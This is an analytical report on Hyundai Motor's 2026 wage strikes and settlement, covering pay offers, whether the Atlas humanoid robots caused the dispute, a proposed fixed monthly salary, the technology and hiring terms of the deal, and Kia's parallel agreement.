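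This estimate could be too high or too low. It assumes that Hyundai would otherwise have built cars at the full rate throughout those hours and could not make any of them up later with overtime. But it leaves out the weekend shifts that members refused to work, although Money Today's *Performance bonus of 400% plus 12.7 million won* (2026) says the total includes them. The 2.3 trillion won is revenue, and does not subtract what Hyundai saved on materials for the cars it did not build. The lost vehicles are about 3 percent of Hyundai's annual production capacity in Korea.

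The strikes hurt others too. Suppliers had to cope with the stoppages, and Hyundai did not pay members for the hours they were out.

### What the company's offers show

Choi Young-il had tried to head off the strikes with a statement on 10 July. He said a strike had never led the company to raise its offer or make up lost wages (표, 2026, *현대차 대표이사 “노조, 해고자 복직·정년연장 요구…파업 유감”*). Management later improved its offer twice.

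| | Monthly base pay | Performance bonus | Shares | Extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union's demand | 149,600 won | 30% of net profit | – | – |
| First offer, early July | 79,000 won | 350% + 9 million won | 10 | – |
| Third offer, 8 July | 89,000 won | 350% + 10 million won | 15 | – |
| Fourth offer, August | 98,000 won | 400% + 12.2 million won | 15 | 200,000 won in vouchers |
| Fifth offer, 24–25 August | 100,000 won | 400% + 12.7 million won | 15 | 500,000 won in welfare points |

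The bonus percentages refer to monthly base pay. According to 신 (2026), in *현대차 노조, 13일부터 사흘간 부분파업···15차 교섭도 끝내 결렬*, the third offer raised base pay, the bonus and the number of shares, so the second fell somewhere between the first and third. Edaily's Lee reported the last two offers.

After the strikes began, Hyundai improved its offer mostly through one-off payments. Base pay rose by only 11,000 won between the third and fifth offers, less than a fifth of the remaining gap, while the bonus grew by 2.7 million won in cash and half a month's base pay. AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026) gives the final base-pay increase as 4.1 percent, which implies base pay of around 2.4 million won a month. Including the welfare points, each member gained roughly 4.5 million won in the first year compared with the July offer.

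At the union's average salary figure of 100 million won, a member would lose about 3 million won for 60 hours off work. The average striker probably came out somewhat ahead, though refusing weekend overtime would have reduced or erased the gain. Management may also have always planned to pay more and held it back until the end of the talks. Even so, Choi Young-il's claim looks wrong for 2026, or at least hard to defend to someone who had just voted on the fifth offer.

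On the other demands, the company agreed to hire 500 production workers, after arguing in July for flexible staffing. But the two sides postponed the increase in the regular bonus to 2027 and tied a later retirement age to a change in the law.

The terms on robots appear to have barely changed after the first week of July. By then the two sides had agreed to respond jointly to new technology and to consult about new businesses. The August agreement, which Reuters saw, commits them to discuss employment matters when the company rolls out new businesses, AsiaOne reports. The final wording may be firmer than the July draft in places. But if the union had been striking mainly over Atlas, 60 hours of strikes would probably have changed the terms on robots more.

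### Whether it was a strike over robots

Several journalists described the strikes as the first over humanoid robots. Yoo (2026) wrote in *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* that the union had walked out because it opposed the plan to put Atlas on the production line, and called this a world first for the car industry. The Chinese business site Huxiu made the same claim about the full strike in *今天，现代汽车罢工了，怕机器人抢饭碗* (2026). Carscoops covered the July strikes in *The AI Robots Won’t Strike, So Hyundai’s Workers Did It First* (2026).

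Yoo's article is a weak basis for such a large claim. It dates the start of the strike to 15 July, two days late. Hyundai's workers were also due to join a national strike by the Korean Metal Workers' Union on the 15th, so that day's stoppage had a second purpose not specific to Hyundai's robots. Yoo quotes the union as insisting that workers consent before Atlas takes "a single step onto the production line", which shows that the January slogan was still in use. But the article also quotes a Hyundai official as saying that labour and management had agreed to study the matter jointly and that nobody had made a decision. Huxiu identifies pay as the core of the union's demands in the same article that calls the strike a first for robots.

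The negotiators mostly talked about issues other than robots. In the July statement, Choi Young-il blamed the strike on the demands for rehiring and a later retirement age. He asked how the company could discuss reinstating people whose dismissals the courts had already upheld, and pointed out that only ten months earlier the two sides had agreed to leave the retirement age until after legislation. Management had a reason to pick these two demands, since the public was likely to find them unreasonable. But when the union's spokesman, Kim Jin-wook, was asked on the day of the full strike what divided the sides, he also named the retirement age, along with bonuses, "among other issues", according to The Straits Times. After the settlement, Money Today and Financial News both listed the regular bonus, the retirement age and the dismissed workers as the points that had led to the strikes, and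 neither listed robots.

An Asia Business Daily column, *Will Hyundai Motor's Labor Union Be Able to Strike*, took much the same view before the strikes began. It criticized the union for talking firmly about robots while the dispute "still revolves around the size of performance-based bonuses". The columnist thought this was a mistake because each strike would give management another reason to automate, and by 2036 the union might no longer be able to stop the lines. Hyundai hardly needed strikes as a reason, since it had announced Atlas months before the 2026 walkouts, but losing 120 hours to strikes at a plant in one summer does strengthen the case for robots.

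Other reporters in Korea gave automation more weight. In June, Lee called it a "new core agenda" and wrote that the union was threatening to strike unless Hyundai accepted its AI demand. In July, an industry official told Lee that the AI guarantees had made an early settlement harder (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor, Kia, GM Korea on verge of strike*). Newspim's *완성차 하투, 임금보다 '미래 일감' 요구…AI·로봇이 바꾼 노사협상* (2026) argued that the year's strikes across the car industry were more about jobs after automation than about pay.

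These accounts are right that the robot issue complicated the talks, but the order of events counts against the stronger claim that it caused the strike. Lee expected a strike if management kept rejecting the AI demand, but the two sides made progress on AI in early July and the union struck the following week. The union had also struck in 2025, before the Group had announced a date for Atlas.

The 2025 strikes, however, lasted only 16 hours and cost about 400 billion won, according to Lee. The union held out nearly four times as long in 2026, and robots could have been part of the reason. An industry expert quoted by 설 instead pointed to a recent bonus deal at Samsung Electronics. The expert said the union had long opened with unrealistic demands and settled for less, but the Samsung deal had convinced unions that they could get more by fighting to the end. The union also had a new leader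 with a reputation as a hardliner. The extra money in the final offers went mainly into bonuses, which fits either of these explanations better than it fits a fear of Atlas.

Robots probably mattered most in the dispute over hiring. 양 reports that in early July the union wanted guaranteed recruitment because it expected the shift to new kinds of car to make jobs less secure. Management replied that it needed flexibility to account for automation and rising productivity. This was an argument about Atlas even if neither side mentioned it, because every vacancy Hyundai filled with a person would leave one fewer place for a robot.

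## Protecting pay if robots reduce working hours

Hyundai's production workers earn part of their income from overtime, night work and weekend work. If robots made those hours unnecessary, the workers' pay would fall even if the company dismissed nobody. A promise to hire more people wouldn't prevent that loss. The union proposed a full monthly salary system, which would pay a fixed sum each month regardless of hours worked. On 8 July the company and the union agreed to study the idea but did not agree to adopt it.

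### Hourly pay and its allowances

Lee (2026), in *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test*, reports that Hyundai moved its production workers to monthly salaries in 2012 but kept paying overtime and night-shift allowances for the hours they worked. Their pay therefore combines a steady basic income with an amount that changes from month to month. Financial News is only partly right to describe it as an hourly system nearly 60 years old.

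Workers also receive an allowance for "special duty", extra shifts outside the normal week, usually on Saturdays. The union refused to work these shifts on all four Saturdays in July and also held 30 hours of strikes on each of the two daily shifts. Hyundai lost an estimated 42,510 vehicles of production as a result, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor workers to stage 4-day partial strikes amid wage dispute* (2026). At about 460 vehicles an hour, the strikes account for 27,600 of these. The remaining 14,900 or so equal roughly eight hours of production each Saturday. If the two shifts had divided this work evenly, each worker would have had about 16 hours of special duty that month, though some departments probably had much more than others.

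Hyundai has cut night work before. Its factories had run through the night since the Ulsan plant opened in 1967. *Hyundai Motor drops overnight shift* (Kim, 2013) reported that this ended in March 2013, when the company introduced two consecutive day and evening shifts. The new late shift ran from 3:30 p.m. to 1:10 a.m., including an hour of overtime, according to WardsAuto's *Hyundai, Union Reach Tentative Labor Deal*. Korean law counts work between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. as night work, so the change cut the late shift's night hours from up to eight to about three. The company and the union agreed on it in 2012, the same year Hyundai introduced monthly salaries, so they have dealt with shorter hours and a new pay system at about the same time before.

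### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, apart from the premiums, which are the legal minimum in Korea. A worker earns 20,000 won an hour and works 174 basic hours a month, or 40 a week. The worker also does 20 hours of overtime a month at time and a half. Forty of the month's hours fall at night and earn an extra 50 percent. Robots then remove all the overtime and half the night hours, while the basic hours stay the same.

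| | Before robots | After robots |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pay, 174 hours | 3,480,000 won | 3,480,000 won |
| Overtime, 20 hours falling to none | 600,000 won | 0 |
| Night premium, 40 hours falling to 20 | 400,000 won | 200,000 won |
| Total | 4,480,000 won | 3,680,000 won |

The worker's hours fall by only about 10 percent, but monthly pay falls by 800,000 won, or about 18 percent, because the lost hours are the best paid.

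Robots would not necessarily reduce working hours. If Atlas sorted parts for an assembly line that still needed people, the sorters might lose their posts, but the line would run for as long as before and the people on it would keep their overtime. Hours would fall more widely if automation let Hyundai build the same number of cars in less time, or if robots could do the night and Saturday work with few people present. Using robots only to sort parts is unlikely to do either, so the risk to overtime pay will probably be greater once robots assemble components, which the Group plans for 2030.

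The union's own demands could also reduce pay calculated by the hour. The union wanted shorter working hours, and Lee Jong-cheol had campaigned for a 35-hour week. In the example, a 35-hour week would reduce basic hours to about 152 a month and basic pay by about 440,000 won, unless the hourly rate rose. A full monthly salary would therefore protect members from losing pay under a reform that many of them wanted, even if Hyundai never used humanoids at Ulsan.

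### The level of the salary

How much income a fixed salary would preserve depends on the level the two sides agree on. The next table compares four possible salaries with what the same invented worker would have earned on hourly pay.

| Fixed monthly salary | What it includes | Compared with hourly pay before robots | Compared with hourly pay after robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,480,000 won | Basic pay and all the earlier allowances | The same | 800,000 won more |
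| 3,980,000 won | Basic pay and half the earlier allowances | 500,000 won less | 300,000 won more |
| 3,680,000 won | Basic pay and the allowances left after automation | 800,000 won less | The same |
| 3,480,000 won | Basic pay only | 1,000,000 won less | 200,000 won less |

The highest salary level fully protects the worker, but the lowest pays less than hourly wages would even after robots reduce working hours. The choice of reference period is therefore important. A salary based on average earnings before automation would preserve most of the workers' income, while one based on earnings after hours had fallen would lock in the loss. Even 2026 would be a poor reference year, because members lost pay during the strikes and turned down Saturday work.

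The salary might also cover only some of the allowances. Financial News describes a fixed amount regardless of working hours, but Lee writes that the reform would convert "part of the variable pay" into fixed wages. If the salary included the night premium but left overtime paid by the hour, the worker in the example would still lose 600,000 won a month when the overtime disappeared.

A fixed salary can also leave workers with less than they would earn by the hour in busy periods. If demand rose and the same worker did 40 hours of overtime instead of 20, pay calculated by the hour would come to 5.08 million won. A fixed salary of 4.48 million won would be 600,000 won less, unless the contract provided extra pay above a certain number of hours.

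Bonuses could make the reform much more expensive for Hyundai. The union wants a salary centred on base pay, as 설 reports, and Hyundai calculates large bonuses as a percentage of monthly base pay. The regular bonus of 750 percent and the 2026 performance bonus of 400 percent total 1,150 percent, so for every 100,000 won a month that Hyundai moved from allowances into base pay, it would owe another 1.15 million won a year in bonuses at the 2026 rates. Hyundai could avoid this by excluding the converted allowances from the bonus formula, but the union would have good reason to resist.

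### The agreement of 8 July

At the fifteenth session, on 8 July, the two sides agreed to commission a study of the full monthly salary. They would then form a joint task force to discuss when and how to introduce the salary. Financial News expected the task force to consult an outside advisory panel and look at how foreign carmakers pay their workers.

According to Financial News' *Hyundai Motor labor union to stage two-hour partial strikes daily* (2026), the task force would also discuss shorter working hours. It makes sense to discuss the two subjects together, since workers lose much less money from a cut in hours if their pay doesn't depend on how long they work.

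A Hyundai official told Lee that nobody should interpret the agreement "as a decision to adopt the system", although the phrase "timing and method" could suggest that the company had already accepted it and only had to decide when and how to introduce it. The official said the two sides had agreed to examine a "future-oriented advanced wage system" in response to the union's proposal. That description is broad enough to include performance-linked pay, which could make monthly incomes less predictable.

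Edaily's *현대차 노사, 완전월급제 도입 윤관…노사 공동 TFT서 세부안 논의* (2026) reported on 19 July that the task force would draft detailed proposals and that the two sides would negotiate a final plan for the salary in the 2027 collective bargaining. That round is also likely to be the union's next chance to change the technology clause.

An earlier attempt to reform the wage system is also a discouraging precedent. In 2022 the two sides agreed that the system needed revising and set up a joint task force to propose improvements by the end of March 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor to Overhaul Wage System Significantly*. The union had mainly complained about the seniority scale, under which pay rises with length of service. The task force may have changed other parts of the system, but production workers still received overtime and night pay by the hour in 2026.

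### Whether fixed pay would weaken productivity

The experts Lee interviewed in July were mostly sceptical of the proposal. Lee Ho-geun, a professor of automotive engineering at Daeduk University, argued that pay in the car industry has traditionally followed measurable output. He said that workers might work less hard if they no longer saw a link between pay and performance, which would make the company less competitive. He wanted any change to come with a fair evaluation system.

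This objection has a weakness, because Hyundai's allowances reward hours rather than output. A worker who spends two extra hours on a task earns more overtime than one who finishes on time. The speed of an assembly line also limits how much difference individual effort can make. Removing the allowances might reduce motivation in other ways, but the professor offered no evidence from a carmaker that had done so.

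Kim Pil-soo, a professor of automotive technology at Daelim University, made a stronger argument about flexibility. Hyundai uses overtime and weekend shifts to match production to demand. With hourly allowances, its wage bill falls automatically in a slow month. With a fixed salary, it would pay the same whether or not it needed the extra hours, and workers would have less reason to accept a Saturday shift when it did. In the example, a salary of 4.48 million won would cost Hyundai 9.6 million won more per worker each year than hourly pay after automation. The worker would keep exactly that amount, so the two sides cannot both have the full benefit of the shorter hours.

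Hyundai and the union could agree on a salary that covers a set number of hours over a whole year, with extra pay only for hours above that total. People would work longer in busy months and less in quiet ones. Hyundai would keep some flexibility, and workers would have a steady income but less control over their Saturdays.

Hwang Yong-yeon, head of labour policy at the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, said the basic question was how both sides could raise productivity once AI and robots were part of manufacturing. Yoo Il-ho of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry warned that workers at small and medium-sized manufacturers would make similar demands if Hyundai adopted the system. Many of those firms would find a fixed wage bill harder to afford than Hyundai would, which is a reason for caution about copying the system elsewhere but little evidence of whether it would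 work at Hyundai.

The union replies that workers need protection while the technology changes. It argues that as automation spreads, overtime, night work and special shifts will decline, and real incomes will fall under the present system. The hours would fall because of the company's investment, not members' poor work, so it's hard to see why members alone should bear the loss.

Income security could even help productivity. Workers paid by the hour have a reason to oppose machines that finish the work sooner. A guaranteed income would remove that reason, which might make it easier for Hyundai to introduce robots. The 2012 shift agreement offers some support for this, because the union promised to maintain production despite shorter shifts, and Hyundai promised to invest in the equipment needed to do it. A fixed salary could come with a similar promise on output.

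But a fixed salary would not protect jobs, and it might put more of them at risk. If Hyundai could not save money by cutting overtime, it would have to employ fewer people to get the same saving from a robot.

### From August to December

The August settlement does not seem to have moved the proposal forward. Lee's detailed Edaily account of the tentative agreement does not list the salary study among the terms, and neither does *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026), published the day after the ratification vote. They may omit it because the two sides had already settled it in July. There is no sign that either side withdrew from the July agreement, but it is unclear whether the ratified text repeats it.

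No public reports appear to have been published by early December that Hyundai and the union had chosen researchers, received their findings or begun work in the task force. Some of this may have happened without publicity, since the 2027 talks are the more important deadline. Production workers' overtime, night and special-duty pay still depends on the hours they work, so this proposal would not protect them if automation reduced those hours before the two sides reached a final agreement.

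## What the August settlement says about robots and jobs

The August 2026 settlement entitles the union to be told about new robots and to discuss their effects, but the published terms do not let it block them. Negotiators reached the deal early on 25 August, and union members ratified it on 31 August. The deal's most definite promise about jobs is that Hyundai will hire 500 production workers, far fewer than are likely to retire over the same period.

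Union members' monthly base pay rises by 100,000 won ($72). They also receive a bonus of 400 percent of base pay plus 12.7 million won, 15 Hyundai shares and 500,000 won in welfare points. The union valued the package at about 40.8 million won per member, according to 헤럴드경제's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026).

The Korea Times gave the lump sum as 12.5 million won, but Choi, reporting the union's announcement of the vote, gave 12.7 million, as did most other accounts. Reporters also disagree about whether the final session was the sixteenth or the seventeenth.

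### The passage on technology

*현대차 임협 111일만 극적 봉합…'파업 손실' 털고 미래차 전환 속도* (함, 2026) reports that Hyundai and its union put their joint response to new technology in writing. According to the company's account in The Korea Times, both sides consider robotics and physical AI (AI that controls machines) essential to Hyundai's competitiveness and survival. They agreed to "transparently share information on new projects and their implementation processes" and to "jointly respond to future changes in the industry".

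The company seems to have publicised this passage more than the union did. Choi and 헤럴드경제 both reported the union's announcement of the result and listed the pay, the hiring, the retirement age and the dropped damages claims, but didn't mention robots. Edaily's Lee, whose article pictures the union's newsletter on the deal, didn't mention them either. Management had more to gain from the passage, because the union, which had warned of "employment shocks" in January, now agreed that the company needed robots. However, the reporters may have left robots out for lack of space.

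The statement that robots are essential doesn't oblige either side to do anything. The published wording doesn't mention humanoids or the Korean plants, and the union can still object to a particular robot or to the terms of its introduction. But the statement could help Hyundai in a legal dispute. Korean courts expect a union to use a right of consent in good faith, and a union that refused every robot would have to explain why it had signed a statement calling them essential. Financial News translates the word for "essential" as "unavoidable", which sounds more reluctant but would leave the union with much the same problem.

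The promise to share information falls mainly on the company, which has the plans. No account gives a deadline for telling the union. The two sides will share the "state of progress" of new businesses and technologies, according to 홍 (2026), in *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'*. This suggests a project may already be under way when the union learns of it. If Hyundai decided to use Atlas at Ulsan, it could tell the union while studying the idea, after ordering the robots or when they arrived, and in each case claim to have shared its progress. The union had asked for *prior* consultation, which would have ruled out at least the last of these.

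Korean law already requires large employers to consult their workers about new machinery, so the promise adds little on that subject. It may be more useful for projects that the legal duty doesn't clearly cover, such as the robots in Georgia. But Hyundai Motor made the promise, while Hyundai Motor Group drew up the Atlas plan, so the carmaker's managers could say that they weren't entitled to share some of the information.

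The promise to respond jointly is even vaguer. The published accounts mention no committee, list of subjects or rule for resolving a deadlock. The commitment Reuters reported, to discuss employment matters when the company rolls out new businesses, is more specific and amounts to a right of consultation. But management could argue that it doesn't cover a robot sorting parts for an existing assembly line, because the robot is a new technology and not a new business.

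None of the accounts mentions a penalty for breaking these promises. The union could go to court, but it would have to show how much information "transparently" required and when. It also might not have the right to strike, because the amended Trade Union Act treats a breach of an agreement as a labour dispute only on certain subjects, and technology is not one of them. If secret planning led to layoffs, the union could fight them, but only after the plans had been made.

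### What the union promised in return

The union also made commitments. According to Lee's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026), the two sides agreed to work together on labour systems, productivity and manufacturing competitiveness. Money Today's *After a full-scale strike, Hyundai Motor's performance bonus comes to light* (2026) adds that they will try to become more adaptable to change.

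It is unclear from the accounts which labour systems the negotiators had in mind. At Hyundai, the rules that affect productivity most are probably those on line staffing, transfers and working hours. Management could therefore cite the agreement when it wants fewer people on a new line, and the union could cite it in the study of a fixed monthly salary. The wording is loose enough that neither side could easily hold the other to a result.

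In June, according to Herald Business, the union said that the company must not use AI "as a means to replace workers", and the company answered that existing law gave enough protection. In August the company moved from that position and accepted that the subject needed a joint response. However, no published term rules out replacing workers with AI or robots. The Investor describes the passage as an agreement on job security, but the commitments it lists are about sharing information and managing change, and none of them protects a particular job.

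### Five hundred new workers

Hyundai will hire 200 production workers in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. This is probably the easiest job term to enforce, because it specifies numbers and dates. The Supreme Court also accepted in the 2020 case about bereaved relatives that an employer can make binding commitments about hiring.

The first 200 recruits are for what Money Today calls "key positions", which it does not define. If these include maintenance of automated equipment, some of the recruits will maintain the robots.

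The number is low by Hyundai's recent standards. Lokmat Times reported that the 2024 agreement provided for 1,100 recruits over two years, more than twice as many. About 2,000 production workers a year were retiring then. If that rate continues, about 4,000 will leave in 2027 and 2028, and the recruits will replace about one in eight of them.

The true share of retirees replaced could be lower. The union's membership roll shrank by nearly 3,000 in the less than nine months between its leadership election and the August ballot. The two ballots may have counted members differently, and some of those who left were office or research staff. But if 3,000 production workers a year retired, the recruits would replace only one in twelve of them.

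Hyundai has rehired some retired workers on fixed-term contracts since 2019, so a retirement doesn't always leave a post empty straight away. Herald Business notes criticism that this could leave less room for new full-time employees. Rehiring could also make automation easier, because the company can let a contract run out without dismissing anyone.

Lee presents the 500 jobs as a way to ease fears about robots. 함 stresses that Hyundai agreed to them even though it also has to find new posts for the workers from Plant 1 and Line 42. The jobs were a concession by management, which in July had wanted to keep its hiring flexible. The rebuilding is also a reason for low recruitment unrelated to humanoids, because Hyundai is about to close two production lines for 40 months and will need fewer people during that time.

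Still, the union had asked Hyundai to replace everyone who left with a regular employee, and the settlement falls far short of that. The hiring commitment also ends in 2028, the year Atlas starts work in Georgia and two years before the Group wants it to assemble components. Any humanoids at Ulsan would probably arrive after Hyundai had finished this round of hiring.

### Retirement and the other job terms

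The retirement age stays at 60 unless the National Assembly changes the law. If it does, the age at Hyundai will rise to 65, according to The Investor. The company would apply the change at once and not expand the wage-peak system, which cuts older workers' pay, 함 reports.

Hyundai would have to obey a new retirement law anyway, so the union gained only quick adoption and a limit on pay cuts. Quick adoption could matter if the Assembly gave employers several years to adapt. But the union had wanted to abolish the wage-peak system altogether.

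A later retirement age would make the dispute over robots harder to settle. Hyundai could make room for Atlas by not hiring replacements for workers who retire, but if the Assembly raised the age from 60 to 65 in a single step, almost nobody would reach retirement age for five years. The company would then have to move people out of their jobs or wait to bring in the robots. A gradual increase would have a milder effect. Money Today reports that conflict could resume depending on how fast the Assembly deals with the bill, though the observers it cites were referring to retirement rather than automation.

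Edaily's Lee also mentions an agreement on the basic labour rights of indirectly employed workers, but does not give its terms. In June the company had refused to discuss these rights. The terms could matter for Atlas because subcontractors' employees have done much of the parts sorting.

The company also agreed to lift ten asset freezes, worth 21.37 billion won ($15 million), that it had obtained while claiming damages over union activities. The two sides left the dismissed members' return to further talks.

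### Limits the union did not get

The table compares the limits a union might want on robots with the published terms of the settlement.

| Possible limit | In the published terms? | Closest term |
|---|---|---|
| Union consent before robots arrive | No | Shared information and a joint response |
| A cap on the number of robots | No | None |
| A ban on layoffs | No | Discussion of employment matters in new businesses |
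| Retraining for affected workers | No | None, though a joint response could include it |
| A minimum number of workers | No | 500 hires in 2027 and 2028 |

The missing ban on layoffs is probably the least urgent of these. Hyundai has little reason to dismiss production workers while thousands are retiring, and Korean law already restricts layoffs. A staffing minimum would matter much more, because it would stop the company from gradually replacing retired workers with robots. Kia's union negotiated such a minimum for the Hwaseong factory, but it was bargaining over a specific building with an opening date. Hyundai had no plan for humanoids in Korea on which its union could base a number.

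The lack of retraining in the settlement is more surprising. The union had put it on the agenda in 2019, the ILO's employment director recommended it in January, and it would have cost management far less than a staffing guarantee.

No account reports a change to the procedure for agreeing on new technology. The clause in the collective agreement was not formally open to renegotiation in a wage year. The Employment Stability Committee still deals with transfers, and shop-floor delegates still negotiate how many people a line needs. Any right of consent the union had in January seems to have been unchanged in September.

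In early July the two sides were close to a special accord on consultation. 이데일리 reported that it would cover hydrogen fuel cells, in-house batteries, AI and the electric vehicle plants. The August reports don't mention an accord by that name, but the promise to discuss employment in new businesses looks like part of it, so the negotiators may have carried some or all of the July text into the settlement. If they did, the company has a wider duty to consult than most of the press suggested, though it could still go ahead over the union's objections.

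### The vote

Of the 39,638 members, 31,166 voted on 31 August. Choi reports 19,183 votes in favour, 11,914 against and 69 invalid. The deal therefore had the support of 61.55 percent of those who voted and 48.4 percent of all members.

The strike had much broader support than the settlement. In June, 86.65 percent of all members, about 34,400 people, voted for it. Even if everyone who approved the settlement had also backed the strike, some 15,000 strike supporters either voted against the settlement or didn't vote. Some of them may have been disappointed. But voting for a strike is also an easy way to strengthen the negotiators, while voting against a deal means losing more pay.

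Like the strike vote, the result is a poor guide to opinion on robots. Members could approve the settlement for the money even if they disliked the technology passage, or reject it over the postponed bonus even if they were happy with robots. Carscoops' *Hyundai Settles With Striking Workers Worried Robots Will Take Their Jobs* said the promise to share information had eased some of the workers' fears, but it quoted no worker who felt that way.

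### Did the union trade robots for hiring?

권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, report an analysis of the deal as a trade between the pace of factory automation and job security. They call it an odd compromise because Hyundai is hiring production workers while planning factories full of robots. They also see some value in a framework for discussing how automation changes jobs.

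The settlement fits the way Hyundai's union has bargained before. Management got a statement that robots are essential, and the union got recruitment that management had been resisting. But the published terms don't set a pace for automation. The union also had little to offer in exchange, because it had no established say over operations in Georgia and nobody had scheduled humanoids for Korea.

The hiring was also a small part of what the union won. At the union's figure for an average salary, 500 workers would cost Hyundai 50 billion won a year. The union valued the pay package at about 1.6 trillion won across the membership, more than 30 times as much. The comparison is rough, because new recruits earn less than the average but stay for decades. Still, it suggests that the negotiators used most of their bargaining power on pay.

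A harsher view is that the union struck for 60 hours and gained no control over robots. This is close to the truth as a description of the new terms, none of which would let the union delay a single Atlas robot. Investors who had bought Hyundai as a robot company evidently did not rush to sell on the day of the deal. The shares were flat while the wider market fell 2 percent, according to the Bahraini newspaper GDN, although relief at the end of the strikes could have hidden some concern about robots.

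The union kept its influence over transfers and line staffing, so this view goes too far if it means that the union is now powerless. Regular reports could make that influence more useful, because a staffing plan can oblige a company to bargain under the labour ministry's guideline, and a union that receives reports is more likely to know when such a plan exists and can demand talks sooner. The second of the two readings is more accurate. The union accepted robots in principle and won no new right to stop them, although it gave up none of its existing rights.

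### The settlement at Kia

Kia and its union, which had made similar demands about new technology, reached their own tentative agreement later on 25 August. In a separate accord on safety and job security, they agreed to respond jointly to the industry's transition, strengthen the company's competitiveness and try to make that competitiveness lead to secure employment, 홍 reports. Job security is an explicit aim in Kia's text, but not in the published summaries of Hyundai's technology passage. Kia and its union only agreed to try to achieve it, and 홍 mentions no specific terms on robots, no guaranteed number of jobs and no right of consent.

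Kia's pay terms were almost the same as Hyundai's. Base pay rose by 100,000 won at both companies, and bonuses at both total 400 percent of base pay plus 12.7 million won. Kia's workers got this without a strike, though they may have benefited from the one at Hyundai, since Kia's managers improved their offer only after Hyundai had settled. The Hyundai strike doesn't seem to have produced clearly stronger language on robots than Kia's union obtained without striking.

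### From September to December

Kia's members were due to vote on 28 August, and by 7 September Financial News (2026) was describing the labour risks in the car industry as subsiding. Hyundai and its union kept negotiating over production in Korea, and in October they agreed on where to build cars during the Ulsan rebuilding. This was the kind of joint planning promised in the August passage, but the Employment Stability Committee had been working on the issue since June and would probably have reached an agreement without that passage.

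The dispute over the Genesis line began in November, about two months after the two sides had promised to respond jointly to change. The delegates won staffing talks by stopping the test car, a more direct form of control than anything in the August settlement.

In early December Hyundai still seemed to have made no decision about humanoids for its Korean plants. The promise to share information will face a harder test when Hyundai starts planning to use Atlas in a Korean factory, because the union will then find out whether the company informs it before or after deciding.
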